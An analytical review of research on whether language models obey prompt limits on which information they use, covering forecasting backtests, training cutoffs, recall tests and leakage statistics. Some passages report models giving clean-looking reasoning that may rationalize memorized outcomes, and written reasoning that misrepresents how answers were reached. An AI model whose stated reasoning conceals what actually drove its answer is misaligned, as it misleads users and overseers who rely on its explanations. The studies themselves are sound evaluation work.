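# Verifying whether language models follow limits on the information they may use

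## What it means to follow a limit on information

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text a user gives it. Users often want an answer that draws on only part of what the model learned. An economist who wants to know how well a model would have forecast interest rates twenty years ago needs an answer that uses no information from after that time. A lawyer asking about one contract wants that contract's terms, even where they differ from the usual ones. Both can write the restriction into the prompt, but they then have to judge whether the model followed it.

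Eliseev and Seleznev, two economists at the Bank of Russia, give a typical example in *Fake Date Tests* (2026). They tell a model that today is May 15, 2005, and supply three figures: the lower bound of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, output grew by 3.6% over the past year and consumer prices rose by 3.5%. They ask for the interest rate on May 15, 2006, and forbid the model to use any knowledge of the world after May 15, 2005, except the figures supplied. The models they tested came out in 2025, so the training text almost certainly contains the 2006 interest rate. One of these models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, received a version of the prompt that moved the limit back to May 2002. It answered 5.0% and justified the figure by the pace at which the Federal Reserve had raised rates in 1994 and 1999. This argument is reasonable, but a model could also write it to justify a figure it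 had already recalled from memory.

A *date limit* is an instruction to use no information from after a stated date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one prompt that forbids a model from "referencing or reasoning about" anything that emerged in a given year or later. Another of their prompts, reprinted in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tells the model that its memory ends on December 31 of the year before that, and that it must assume it never learned of later events. This description of the model is false, but the researchers hope the model will write what a model with such a memory would write.

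A *source limit*, such as the lawyer's request, is an instruction to use only the supplied documents or another named source. It concerns *provenance*, meaning where a claim in the answer came from, whether the supplied source or the model's training. A rule that is not in the contract is excluded regardless of whether it dates from 1950 or last week. One prompt can combine the two kinds of limit. The interest-rate prompt with the 2002 limit excludes everything after May 2002 except three numbers from 2005.

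### Why an instruction cannot remove knowledge

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can produce without finding it in the prompt. This knowledge is stored in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, developers train the model on a large, fixed dataset, refine it with further techniques such as reinforcement learning, and then leave the weights unchanged. Every later answer uses these same weights, and the prompt serves only as input. The model uses the weights and the prompt to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

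A date limit adds a few sentences to that input. These sentences often make some continuations less likely, but they don't change the model's weights. If the user deletes the instruction and asks again, the model can produce the 2006 interest rate as easily as before.

Someone has to change the model to keep the knowledge out altogether. One way is to train it only on text from before the cutoff date. Eliseev and Seleznev cite a research group that built a series of such models, each limited to a particular year, but they add that all such work so far uses models several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones, which lowers their quality. Another way is "machine unlearning", which edits the weights after training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested only prompts and leave open whether unlearning would do better. For a user who can only write prompts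 for an ordinary commercial model, following a limit can only mean that the model behaves as if the knowledge were absent.

### Mention, influence and gain

An answer can mention forbidden information, be influenced by it, and become more accurate because of it. People confuse these, partly because they often occur together. All three occurred in one answer when Li and colleagues imposed a date limit of January 1, 2023, and asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. In its written reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the accession, which no information from before the limit could have shown, and put the probability at 100%. A country did join that year.

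In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a model's output may avoid forbidden facts that still shape its forecast, a pattern they call "surface compliance". Under the same limit, they asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. A Gemini model wrote that ceasefires within a year are relatively rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough anchor, and then gave 4%. No ceasefire came. The reasoning contains nothing from after the limit, but Li and colleagues suspect that it rationalizes an outcome that the weights already held. Their suspicion is reasonable, but this one answer cannot establish it, because a careful forecaster in January 2023 could also have gone below the anchor.

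A model can also mention forbidden information without being influenced by it. It might write that it recalls the outcome, say that it will ignore this, and give the same forecast it would have given without that knowledge. An auditor who counts mentions of forbidden facts would record a violation, even though the recalled outcome did not affect the forecast.

Forbidden information can influence a model's answer without improving it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, allow that leaked information can mislead. A model might reproduce the interest rate from the wrong year. It might also exaggerate its ignorance by moving its forecast away from the outcome it remembers, in which case the forbidden information has determined the answer and made it worse.

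A gain in score is weak evidence of influence, because legitimate knowledge and easy questions also raise scores. Zhang and Stadie split a model's score on past events into skill, leakage and recency. They use "recency" to mean legitimate knowledge that varies with a question's distance from the end of the training data. Part of it is *recency knowledge*, which is background on the period just before an event that helps a forecast without containing the outcome. For example, a model may do well on an election because its training covered the campaign in detail, and a date limit set on the eve of the vote permits the model to use that knowledge.

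*Leakage* means that forbidden information affects the output, whether or not the output mentions it. This influence is harder to observe than a mention, which a reader can find in the text, or a score, which anyone with the outcomes can compute. Detecting it requires knowing what the model would have produced without the forbidden information.

### The standard

That "otherwise" can be made exact. Hold fixed everything the model may use, and imagine that the forbidden part of history had gone differently: the Federal Reserve cut its rate to 1% in 2006, say, and the training text recorded that instead. A model that follows the date limit gives the same spread of answers in both worlds. In symbols,

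*P*(*Y* | *x*, *K*, *F*) = *P*(*Y* | *x*, *K*)

where *Y* is the output, *x* the prompt, *K* the permitted part of what the model learned and *F* the forbidden part. Once the prompt and the permitted knowledge are on the table, the forbidden knowledge should make no further difference to the probability of any answer. Eliseev and Seleznev state the same requirement for date limits in the language of measure theory: the distribution of forecasts may depend only on the statistics in the prompt and on the information available up to the limit.

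The condition concerns a distribution because models choose their tokens partly at random. The same prompt can yield 5.0% in one run and 4.5% in the next, so a difference between two single answers proves little. A model can satisfy the condition without forecasting well, for example by answering 3.0% to every question about interest rates.

The line between *K* and *F* is less clear for source limits. The forbidden part covers nearly every fact the model has learned, yet the model still needs parametric knowledge to read the document. For example, it has to know what "quarterly" means, but it is not allowed to assume a thirty-day notice period because most contracts have one. No instruction settles the many cases in between, such as a trade term that the contract uses but never defines.

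Checking the standard directly would require a second model. Zhang and Stadie define leakage by comparing the actual model with an otherwise identical one whose training left out all text written between the forecast date and the actual model's training cutoff. Outside researchers do not have this second version of a large commercial model, so every practical test substitutes something observable. Much of the disagreement over results is about how good the substitute is.

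### Training cutoffs and release dates

The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains nothing. Many papers call both this date and a date limit "the cutoff", which makes them easy to confuse. A date limit is an instruction in a prompt, and a researcher can set it to any date. The release date, when the developer makes the model available, is later than the training cutoff. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, for a model that OpenAI began to release that September.

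An outcome that became known only after the training cutoff cannot leak from the weights, so researchers who want uncontaminated questions need to know the cutoff date. Developers state it only approximately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers publish the date to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to help anyone separate training data from test questions. The date may describe only the main training run, and user feedback that the developer collected afterwards may add a small amount of more recent information. Some developers, including Mistral, state no date.

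Paleka and colleagues' main example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which OpenAI gives a cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, stating that the model's cutoff was November 2023, and the model answered that the two had met on November 15, 2023, in San Francisco. That meeting was announced on November 8. Paleka and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot confirm a leak, because the press had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. The example does show that the first reply did not accurately measure what the model could produce.

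Their other example doesn't depend on later training data. When the model's stated cutoff was November 2024, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025. A user who never sees the system prompt would mistake the model's knowledge of this fact for parametric knowledge.

Developers sometimes give two dates for one model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data and January 2025 as the end of its "most extensive and reliable" knowledge. A 2026 edition of the overview keeps this distinction, but Anthropic's help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives one date per model. Researchers also sometimes report cutoffs inconsistently. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

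Testing models gives yet other dates. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked several dozen models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which accuracy drops. It compared these dates with the one stated by the developer and the one each model gave when asked.

| Model | Release | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drop in accuracy |
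|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2025 | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024 and June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

GPT-4o's average accuracy drops sharply, yet the same version named the day of the Biden–Xi meeting, so a sharp drop evidently does not rule out scattered knowledge of later events. The measured dates are also less reliable because many models decline to answer questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, and trained refusal is hard to distinguish from ignorance in such data.

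A model's knowledge can also end well before its stated cutoff date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) took monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles and computed which version each model assigned the highest probability. They call that version's date the "effective cutoff". For the RedPajama models it fell in 2019, although the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Web crawls contain many old copies of the same articles, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly.

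If a model's training data runs past the stated cutoff, the model may have seen answers to questions that researchers thought were clean. If its knowledge becomes sparse long before the cutoff, it can seem to follow a limit on using information about events it barely learned about. To guard against the first problem, Paleka and colleagues recommend adding a buffer of a few months to the stated cutoff or using the model's release date as an upper bound. The release date is a firm bound for models whose weights anyone can download, but Pęzik and colleagues consider it less reliable for models that users can reach only through the developer's service.

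### Backtests and the shortage of new events

All this matters most for the *backtest*, an evaluation that asks a model to forecast, as of a past date, events whose outcomes people now know. Accuracy on events within the period that the training data covers is *in-sample accuracy*. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For an event that happened:

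- a forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36
- a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

Under squared-error scoring, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the event happens, raising a forecast from 40% to 70% covers half the distance to certainty but removes three quarters of the penalty. Zhang and Stadie conclude that leaked information moving a forecast only halfway to the truth gives 75% of the improvement that full memorization would.

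Researchers could avoid the problem by asking only about events after a model's release, but there are few to choose from. US output figures appear once a quarter, and a one-year forecast made on release day takes a year to score, by which time the developer has usually released a successor. Li and colleagues note that comparing several models on the same questions requires events later than the latest of their cutoffs. Paleka and colleagues found that the usable window is shrinking, because training cutoffs have moved closer to release dates and new models arrive faster. The remaining window favors short-range questions, some of which are not worth asking. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, more than half of the questions that closed in each month of late 2024 had fewer than twelve forecasters, and some were about whether the question's author would lift weights that day.

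With a date limit, researchers can test a model's forecasts of past events without waiting for new outcomes. Eliseev and Seleznev use 80 quarterly forecast dates from 2005 to 2025, all of which they can score at once. Some forecasting systems also search the web, where search engines' date filters let later pages through, but even without search the test is valid only if the model follows the limit. If information from after the forecast date leaks into the forecasts, the measured accuracy suffers from *lookahead bias* and overstates or, more rarely, understates what the model can do.

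The limit usually falls on the forecast date. In that case, a model's in-sample accuracy would differ from its future accuracy even if it followed the limit perfectly. The limit allows a model forecasting from May 2005 to draw on that spring's speeches, policy announcements and commentary. When the same model forecasts from a date well after its release, with the same three figures in the prompt, it has no such background. Eliseev and Seleznev call the resulting distortion *context bias*. They avoid it in one of their tests by setting the limit three years before the forecast date, which also rules out the recent background.

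## Tests of recall and of outcomes nobody could have foreseen

The simplest way to test a date limit is to set one and then ask for a fact from after it. If the model states the fact and could hardly have guessed it, forbidden information has reached the output. But a model that never learned the fact will seem to obey any limit, so researchers first need to check that it can produce the fact. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this for some questions by asking them without a limit and dropping those the model gets wrong.

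### Asking for a forbidden number

GPT-4o can recall many economic figures. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked it for the US unemployment rate in every month from January 1990 to September 2023, and its answers were off by 0.03 percentage points on average. Its average error for the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, was 0.61% over 8,488 trading days. It remembered less about obscure companies, and its month-end share prices for the smallest ones were off by about 25%.

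The researchers then tested date limits by asking GPT-4o for the earliest official estimate of growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) for each quarter from 1990 to 2023. A line in the system prompt gave the model's knowledge cutoff as December 31, 2010, and the current date as October 1, 2023. In the user's message, they asked the model to restrict its "knowledge pool" to the end of 2010. They tried the system prompt line and the user's message separately, then together.

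With the system prompt alone, GPT-4o scored 98.0% on quarters after 2010 and 97.6% on earlier ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 2.5% as the official growth figure. Growth exceeded 2.5% in 50.4% of quarters, so someone who always answered 3% would be right about half the time. Their introduction calls this task forecasting the direction of growth, which readers could mistake for predicting whether the economy grew or shrank. The same person would have scored much higher on that test, because the US economy grows in most quarters. GPT-4o's answers for the later quarters were also off by only 0.05 percentage points on average. No forecaster could be that accurate, so the model was evidently recalling the figures.

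It is less clear that GPT-4o disobeyed anything. The system prompt falsely described the model but forbade nothing, and it told the model to answer to the best of its recollection. Once the user's message contained the restriction, GPT-4o refused most of the questions. The researchers repeated the test with limits at the end of 2005 and 2015. For the quarters after each limit, the table gives the number of refusals and GPT-4o's score on the questions it answered.

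| Limit at the end of | System prompt only | User's message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0 of 71 refused; 97.2% | 65 of 71 refused; 50.0% | 63 of 71 refused; 50.0% |
| 2010 | 1 of 51 refused; 98.0% | 32 of 50 refused; 66.7% | 38 of 51 refused; 69.2% |
| 2015 | 0 of 31 refused; 100% | 25 of 31 refused; 83.3% | 22 of 31 refused; 55.6% |

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that prompts do not work as constraints, but their GDP results support only a narrower claim. Telling a model a false training cutoff doesn't work, and explicitly asking it to observe the limit mostly produces refusals. A refusal complies with the limit, provided the model would have refused whatever the true figure was, but it is useless to a researcher who wants a forecast.

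The few answers GPT-4o did give are hard to interpret. With both restrictions and the 2010 limit, it correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in nine of thirteen quarters, which could have happened by chance. Its average error was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 1.93 for always answering with the average growth rate. But the 1.93 figure includes the large swings of 2020, and GPT-4o may have answered only for calm quarters.

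An explicit prohibition did fail in another of their tests. They asked GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500 on each trading day and told it to use no knowledge from after the day before. It refused only 42 times in about 8,500, and its answers were off by 0.81% on average. The small error is weak evidence that GPT-4o broke the limit, because the limit permits the previous day's value and the index rarely moves far in a day. When the researchers supplied the two previous closing values, GPT-4o's average error was 0.64% even for days after its training cutoff.

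The direction of the daily change is better evidence of recall. Under the prohibition, GPT-4o got it right 69.6% of the time, although daily movements are hard to predict and always guessing a rise would have been right on only 53.6% of days. Without the prohibition, GPT-4o was right 80.6% of the time, so the prohibition reduced recall but left much of it in place.

A model can also fail to reveal what it remembers when the prompt sets no date limit. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the two previous closing values and asked it to "forecast" the next one, instead of asking what it was, as they had earlier. Its accuracy on the direction of change fell from 80.8% to 48.5%, even though the training data covered those days. The weights still held the closing values, but the new wording did not elicit them. The researchers therefore treat every recall test as a lower bound on what the model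 has memorized, since a model can fail the test and still hold the information.

### Share prices, events and reading lists

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a wider range of questions:

- the share price of a large technology company one year after the limit, where an answer within 3% of the true price counted as leaked
- the exact date of an unexpected event, such as a disaster, from a set of about 300
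- facts about a Wikipedia topic, which the researchers compared with the article as it stood at the time of the limit and with its latest version
- notable computer science papers that had appeared before the limit

A weaker version of each prompt told the model to assume that today was a past date. A stricter version also told it not to use information from after that date. The table gives the percentage of answers that leaked, first under the weaker prompt and then under the stricter one.

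| Question | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price after one year | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
| Event one week after the limit | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Event one year after the limit | 12.1 → 3.5 | 27.9 → 1.9 | 86.1 → 71.7 |
| Facts about a topic | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
| Notable papers | 82.0 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

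The explicit instruction usually helped when the answer was one particular forbidden fact, although it had little effect on Gemini for event dates. The instruction made little difference when the model had to compile a list. This could mean that models recognize a direct request for forbidden information but don't filter what they produce while putting together an answer, though the benchmark doesn't test this cleanly. None of its tasks involves working out a consequence of a forbidden fact, such as how a company's suppliers fared after a disaster the model is supposed to know nothing about. The lists also differ from the other questions in ways unrelated to obedience.

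One difference is in the scoring. Under the benchmark's general definition, a list leaks if any item in it leaks, so a longer answer has more chances to fail. Another difference is how precisely the model must date its knowledge. In one example, Liu and colleagues set the date to July 1, 2014, and asked for the most notable deep learning papers of that year. To comply, a model has to know whether a paper appeared in May or in September. A model that knows only the year can break the limit while trying to keep it. Liu and colleagues suspect that publication dates are a minor detail in the training text.

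The other tasks have problems too. In the sample question about an event, the model must assume that it is January 28, 2012, and say when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. The accident happened on January 13, so a correct answer doesn't violate the limit. If the dataset contains many questions like this one, the leakage rates for events are too high.

GPT-4o improved on share prices, but the average gap between its answers and human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491. GPT-4o may have exaggerated its ignorance by avoiding the prices it remembered. A more innocent explanation is stock splits. Amazon and Alphabet each split one share into twenty in mid-2022, so an honest forecaster in late 2021 would have named a price in the thousands for a share that later traded at around a hundred dollars. If that is the reason, some of GPT-4o's worst forecasts were the ones that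  best followed the limit on what it could use.

Liu and colleagues had the most success when, after the model answered the weaker prompt, they asked whether it had used later information and told it to redo the answer if so. Gemini's leakage rate for events one week after the limit fell to 20.0%, and Claude's to 2.7%. A model that changes its answer because it recognizes the true price has let that price influence the new answer, which is a weakness if the goal is a forecast.

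All three models came out in 2024, and their developers have released several generations since, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. However, the model in Li and colleagues' NATO example came out in 2025 and had the same problem.

### Knowing when a fact became known

A model can leave out later information only if it can tell which information is later. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) examined this ability in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using statistical agencies' revisions to their figures. An agency publishes a first estimate of GDP growth soon after a quarter ends and may revise it for years, so an economist forecasting in real time has only the early estimates for recent quarters.

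Crane and colleagues asked the model for the first estimate of growth in each quarter and, in a separate prompt, for the fully revised figure. They set no date limit. They then compared the model's answers for 1980 to 2019 with both published series. When they asked for the first estimate, the weighted average that best matched the answers put 66% of the weight on the first estimate and 34% on the revised figure. If an agency first reported growth of 2% and later corrected it to 4%, a model that followed this average would recall a first estimate of about 2.7%. When they asked for the revised figure, the first estimate still received 41% of the weight.

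The researchers attribute this to the training text, much of which discusses GDP without identifying the version. A model with such a memory cannot fully comply with a date limit, however the prompt is worded. Even if it discards everything it takes to be later information, the figures it starts from already contain some later corrections.

A model may also be wrong about which data had been released by a given day. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues told the model to assume that it was 5 p.m. and asked for the latest month covered by each of 13 economic indicators. They repeated every question ten times. On 20.2% of days, more than half of the answers for at least one indicator named data that had not yet been released. Most of these errors occurred just before the actual release. In early January 2015, for example, the model treated the December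 employment report as already available. The report normally comes out on the first Friday of the month, but this one came out a week later, on January 9.

The model also made the opposite mistake, citing old data after new data had come out. Prompting it to be less cautious made its answers about construction spending more accurate, but for consumer prices it mainly replaced stale answers with premature ones. A stricter prohibition would not correct these ordinary errors of memory.

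Crane and colleagues also asked the model to forecast the next quarter's figures as of past dates. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the median professional forecast, and often somewhat better. The researchers don't take this as proof of leakage, because a language model might simply be a good forecaster.

### Outcomes nobody could have foreseen

The same ambiguity affects every accurate forecast of a past event. Like Zhang and Stadie, Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare the actual model with one whose training stopped at the forecast date. They prove more generally that, however many prompts a researcher tries, the actual model's answers under a date limit are consistent with any answer from the other model. A wrong forecast is also ambiguous, because the model may have made a real mistake or imitated what people believed at the time.

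This result is so strong because the proof assumes nothing about how the two models relate or how predictable the event was. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, add an assumption of the second kind: nobody could have foreseen certain outcomes from the permitted information. They split an outcome into two parts,

*Y* = *μ*(*X*, *I*) + *ε*

where *X* is the text in the prompt, *I* is the permitted information, *μ* is the best forecast that anyone could make from the two, and *ε* is what remains. The remainder is independent of everything the forecaster may use. A model that uses only permitted information can therefore be right about *μ*, but it cannot be systematically right about *ε*. If its forecasts correlate with *ε*, forbidden information has affected them.

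Usually nobody can compute *ε*, because nobody knows what the best possible forecast would have been. Sarkar and Vafa avoid this problem by choosing cases where they believe the permitted information doesn't help predict the outcome. Any success beyond chance must then come from some other source.

Their first case is the Covid-19 pandemic. They took 1,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, the first 2,000 characters of each call and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020, considering only information up to and including the call. The term "COVID-19" did not exist then, yet it appeared in 6.8% of the answers, and in 12.2% when the researchers removed the sentence that set the limit. The limit thus reduced the share of answers containing the term by a little under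 half.

This is about as strong as evidence of leakage gets, because a shrewd analyst in 2019 might have warned of a pandemic but could not have used a name that nobody had yet coined.

Sarkar and Vafa's second case was elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. For each of 732 races, they gave the base version of the same model short biographies of the two leading candidates, told it to use only information from before election day, and had it name the more likely winner. In races won by 0.5% to 2%, the model was right 70–80% of the time.

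When a researcher selects only the closest races, each result can be nearly a coin toss, so knowing who began as the clear favorite is little help in predicting the winner. A candidate who led by ten points and finishes within half a point of the opponent has lost nearly the whole lead, and small accidents decide who wins.

The election result is less reliable than the pandemic one. Few House races end this close, so the accuracy figure is based on a small number of cases. It also depends on the biographies the researchers downloaded from the website Ballotpedia. If a biography mentions something from after the vote, the forbidden information came from the prompt rather than the model's weights. Sarkar and Vafa removed the date limit only in the pandemic test, so the election figures do not show whether the limit had any effect.

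### Removing the clues

Some researchers try to prevent leakage by anonymizing the prompt so that the model cannot connect the text with later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this on executives' opening statements from earnings calls, after a language model had replaced the names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the company in every statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's statements but for only about 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. Across a wider sample, it identified 66% of large companies and 31% of small ones. Sarkar and Vafa report similar results for GPT-4, which identified 70% of companies after the researchers removed each company's name and 61% after they also removed its products.

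Companies are harder to identify from shorter anonymized texts. Given single anonymized headlines about the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4% for random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

Identifying a company isn't leakage by itself, because a date limit usually allows the model to know how news about Apple tends to read. In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o reduce each headline to an anonymous sentence about its likely effect on the firm. From these sentences, the model identified Apple 46% of the time for headlines within its training period and 39% for later headlines, whose outcomes it could not remember. Anonymization can therefore fail to hide the company even when no forbidden information reaches the answer. This failure matters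 because a model that recognizes the company and the date can also recall what the company's shares did next.

### Influence without a recognizable fact

Sarkar and Vafa say their tests can establish leakage but cannot rule it out. An answer that never mentions Covid-19 may still give more weight to risks that the pandemic made real. To check for this, the researchers ran the same prompt on calls from late 2018 and asked for the risks of 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those answers, compared with 8.0% of the answers about 2020. When they added "supply chain" to the search terms, the shares were 19.7% and 26.6%. They interpret the increase as a sign that leakage had shifted the general content of the answers.

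The figures for supply chains don't support this well. Subtracting the answers with pandemic terms leaves 17.5% that mentioned only supply chains for 2019 and 18.6% for 2020. With 1,000 answers in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Nearly all of the increase came from the pandemic terms, which a reader would have recognized anyway. Supply chains were also a legitimate concern in late 2019, since the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other's goods.

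Crane and colleagues used a regression to look for hidden influence from later data. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first estimate of GDP growth in a given quarter and told it not to use data for any later quarter. They then compared the model's error (the published figure minus the model's answer) with the surprise in the following quarter (its published growth minus what professional forecasters had expected). If the model follows the instruction, the two should be unrelated. A model whose memory blurs neighboring quarters would give too high an answer whenever the next quarter turned out unexpectedly strong.

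A simple comparison showed no relationship between unexpected growth in the next quarter and the model's answer for the current one. A relationship appeared after the researchers controlled for the current quarter's actual growth, growth in the two quarters before it, and the professionals' forecast for the next quarter. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each percentage point of unexpected growth went with an answer about 0.16 points higher. From 1960 to 1989, the effect was 0.27 points. Both estimates are at least four times their standard errors. In the full sample from 1960 to 2024, the effect was close to zero, perhaps because that sample includes the extreme figures of 2020. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which is fair because the result depends on the controls and the choice of years.

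The test also assumes that professional forecasts are rational, meaning that they use all the information available at the time. If so, the surprise serves as *ε*, and no permitted information can predict it. But economists have found that the median professional forecast is not rational in this sense. A model might therefore predict part of the surprise from permitted information that the professionals neglected, and this would wrongly appear as leakage in the regression.

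Crane and colleagues reply that such a model would have to forecast further ahead than the professionals while making errors about the current quarter that the same insight could have corrected. They consider this implausible, though not impossible, and blurred memory does seem the more likely explanation. But the regression can only detect an average effect across decades of quarterly answers. It cannot show whether a single forecast, such as the 4% chance of a ceasefire that Li and colleagues found suspicious, was influenced by knowledge of the outcome.

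## Comparing accuracy before and after the training cutoff

A single forecast rarely shows whether the model used a memorized outcome, but average accuracy over many forecasts might. Events after the training cutoff provide a baseline because their outcomes can't be in the training data. If a date limit stops a model from using memorized outcomes, its forecasts should be no more accurate for events before the cutoff than for events after it.

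Li and colleagues ran this comparison on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. They told each model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date before any question resolved. They also asked the questions without this limit. To give all nine models the same questions, they split them into 201 that resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff (April 2024) and 276 that resolved after the latest (January 2025). Each model answered every question three times under each prompt, and the researchers averaged the answers.

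### What the date limit changed

Without the limit, the models had much better Brier scores on the earlier questions. Adding the limit closed 48% of this gap. In business it closed 91% and left a difference of 0.010, but in politics and geopolitics it closed 33% and left 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that wars and elections receive so much coverage that an instruction does less to suppress the models' knowledge of their outcomes. The figures fit this explanation, although each of the six subject areas contains only a fraction of the questions.

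The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. With no date limit, this made the forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones. They think a model that answers immediately can recall the outcome, and that writing out reasons interferes with this recall. With the limit in place, step-by-step reasoning did not narrow the gap further. The table shows the gap that remained under the limit and the results of an audit of the written reasoning.

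| Models | Gap, immediate answer | Gap, step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning free of forbidden facts | Reasoning logically consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning models were GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained them with reinforcement learning to reason at length. They forecast the later questions well but kept a larger advantage on the earlier ones. For the audit, GPT-4o looked for contradictions and for references to anything nobody could have known by the date of the limit. Human annotators checked 36 of its verdicts on each point and agreed with 94%.

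Li and colleagues think reinforcement learning explains both results. It rewards correct answers as well as reasoning that follows instructions, so a model that has memorized an outcome may learn to justify it without appearing to rely on memory. Other research has found that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but this experiment did not test whether reinforcement learning is responsible. The reasoning models may instead have memorized more, since the other group includes a model with only 20 billion weights. The grouping is also debatable, because OpenAI released two of the six "other" models as reasoning models. The difference between 98.8% and 98.2% could easily be due to chance.

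More importantly, a gap remained even though nearly all the reasoning was clean. Suppose every answer the auditor flagged had improved from a 50% guess to a certain, correct forecast. Because fewer than 2% of answers were flagged, the average Brier score would improve by less than 0.005, far too little to produce a gap of 0.067. Either forbidden information influenced forecasts whose reasoning never mentioned it, or the gap has some other cause.

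### Were the later questions harder?

The two groups contain different questions, so the later ones may have been harder. Li and colleagues checked this using forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24.

The table lists the models' averages as results under the date limit, but a gap of 0.13 is nearly twice what the researchers report elsewhere for that condition. Since the limit closed 48% of the gap, 0.13 is about what one would expect without the limit. Even so, the gaps of 0.064 and 0.086 are much larger than the human gap.

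A second check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's stated training cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on them and DeepSeek scored 0.136, where lower is better. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, the two models scored about the same (0.21 for GPT-5.1 and 0.23 for DeepSeek), so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions doesn't seem to come from better forecasting.

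Li and colleagues also plotted these two models' scores by quarter. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. If the questions had become harder, both models' scores should have worsened at the same time.

However, the quarterly scores look noisy. If DeepSeek's score rose by 0.17 from 0.136, it would be about 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% every time and well above its average of 0.23 on later questions. The two sets of figures may come from different prompts, which would explain part of the mismatch.

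One of the published examples also suggests that the later group includes questions whose answers the model could have seen in training. The question was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025. The ceasefire began in November 2024, but the researchers list a January 2025 cutoff for the Gemini model that answered, and the model's reasoning cites a report from November 25, 2024. Errors like this would make the gap too small, so they don't explain the gap.

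### The same pattern without memorized outcomes

A model's knowledge of recent events helps it forecast events around its cutoff but then goes out of date. None of these checks rules out that this causes the drop in accuracy after the cutoff, which could happen even if the later questions were no harder and the model had memorized no outcomes.

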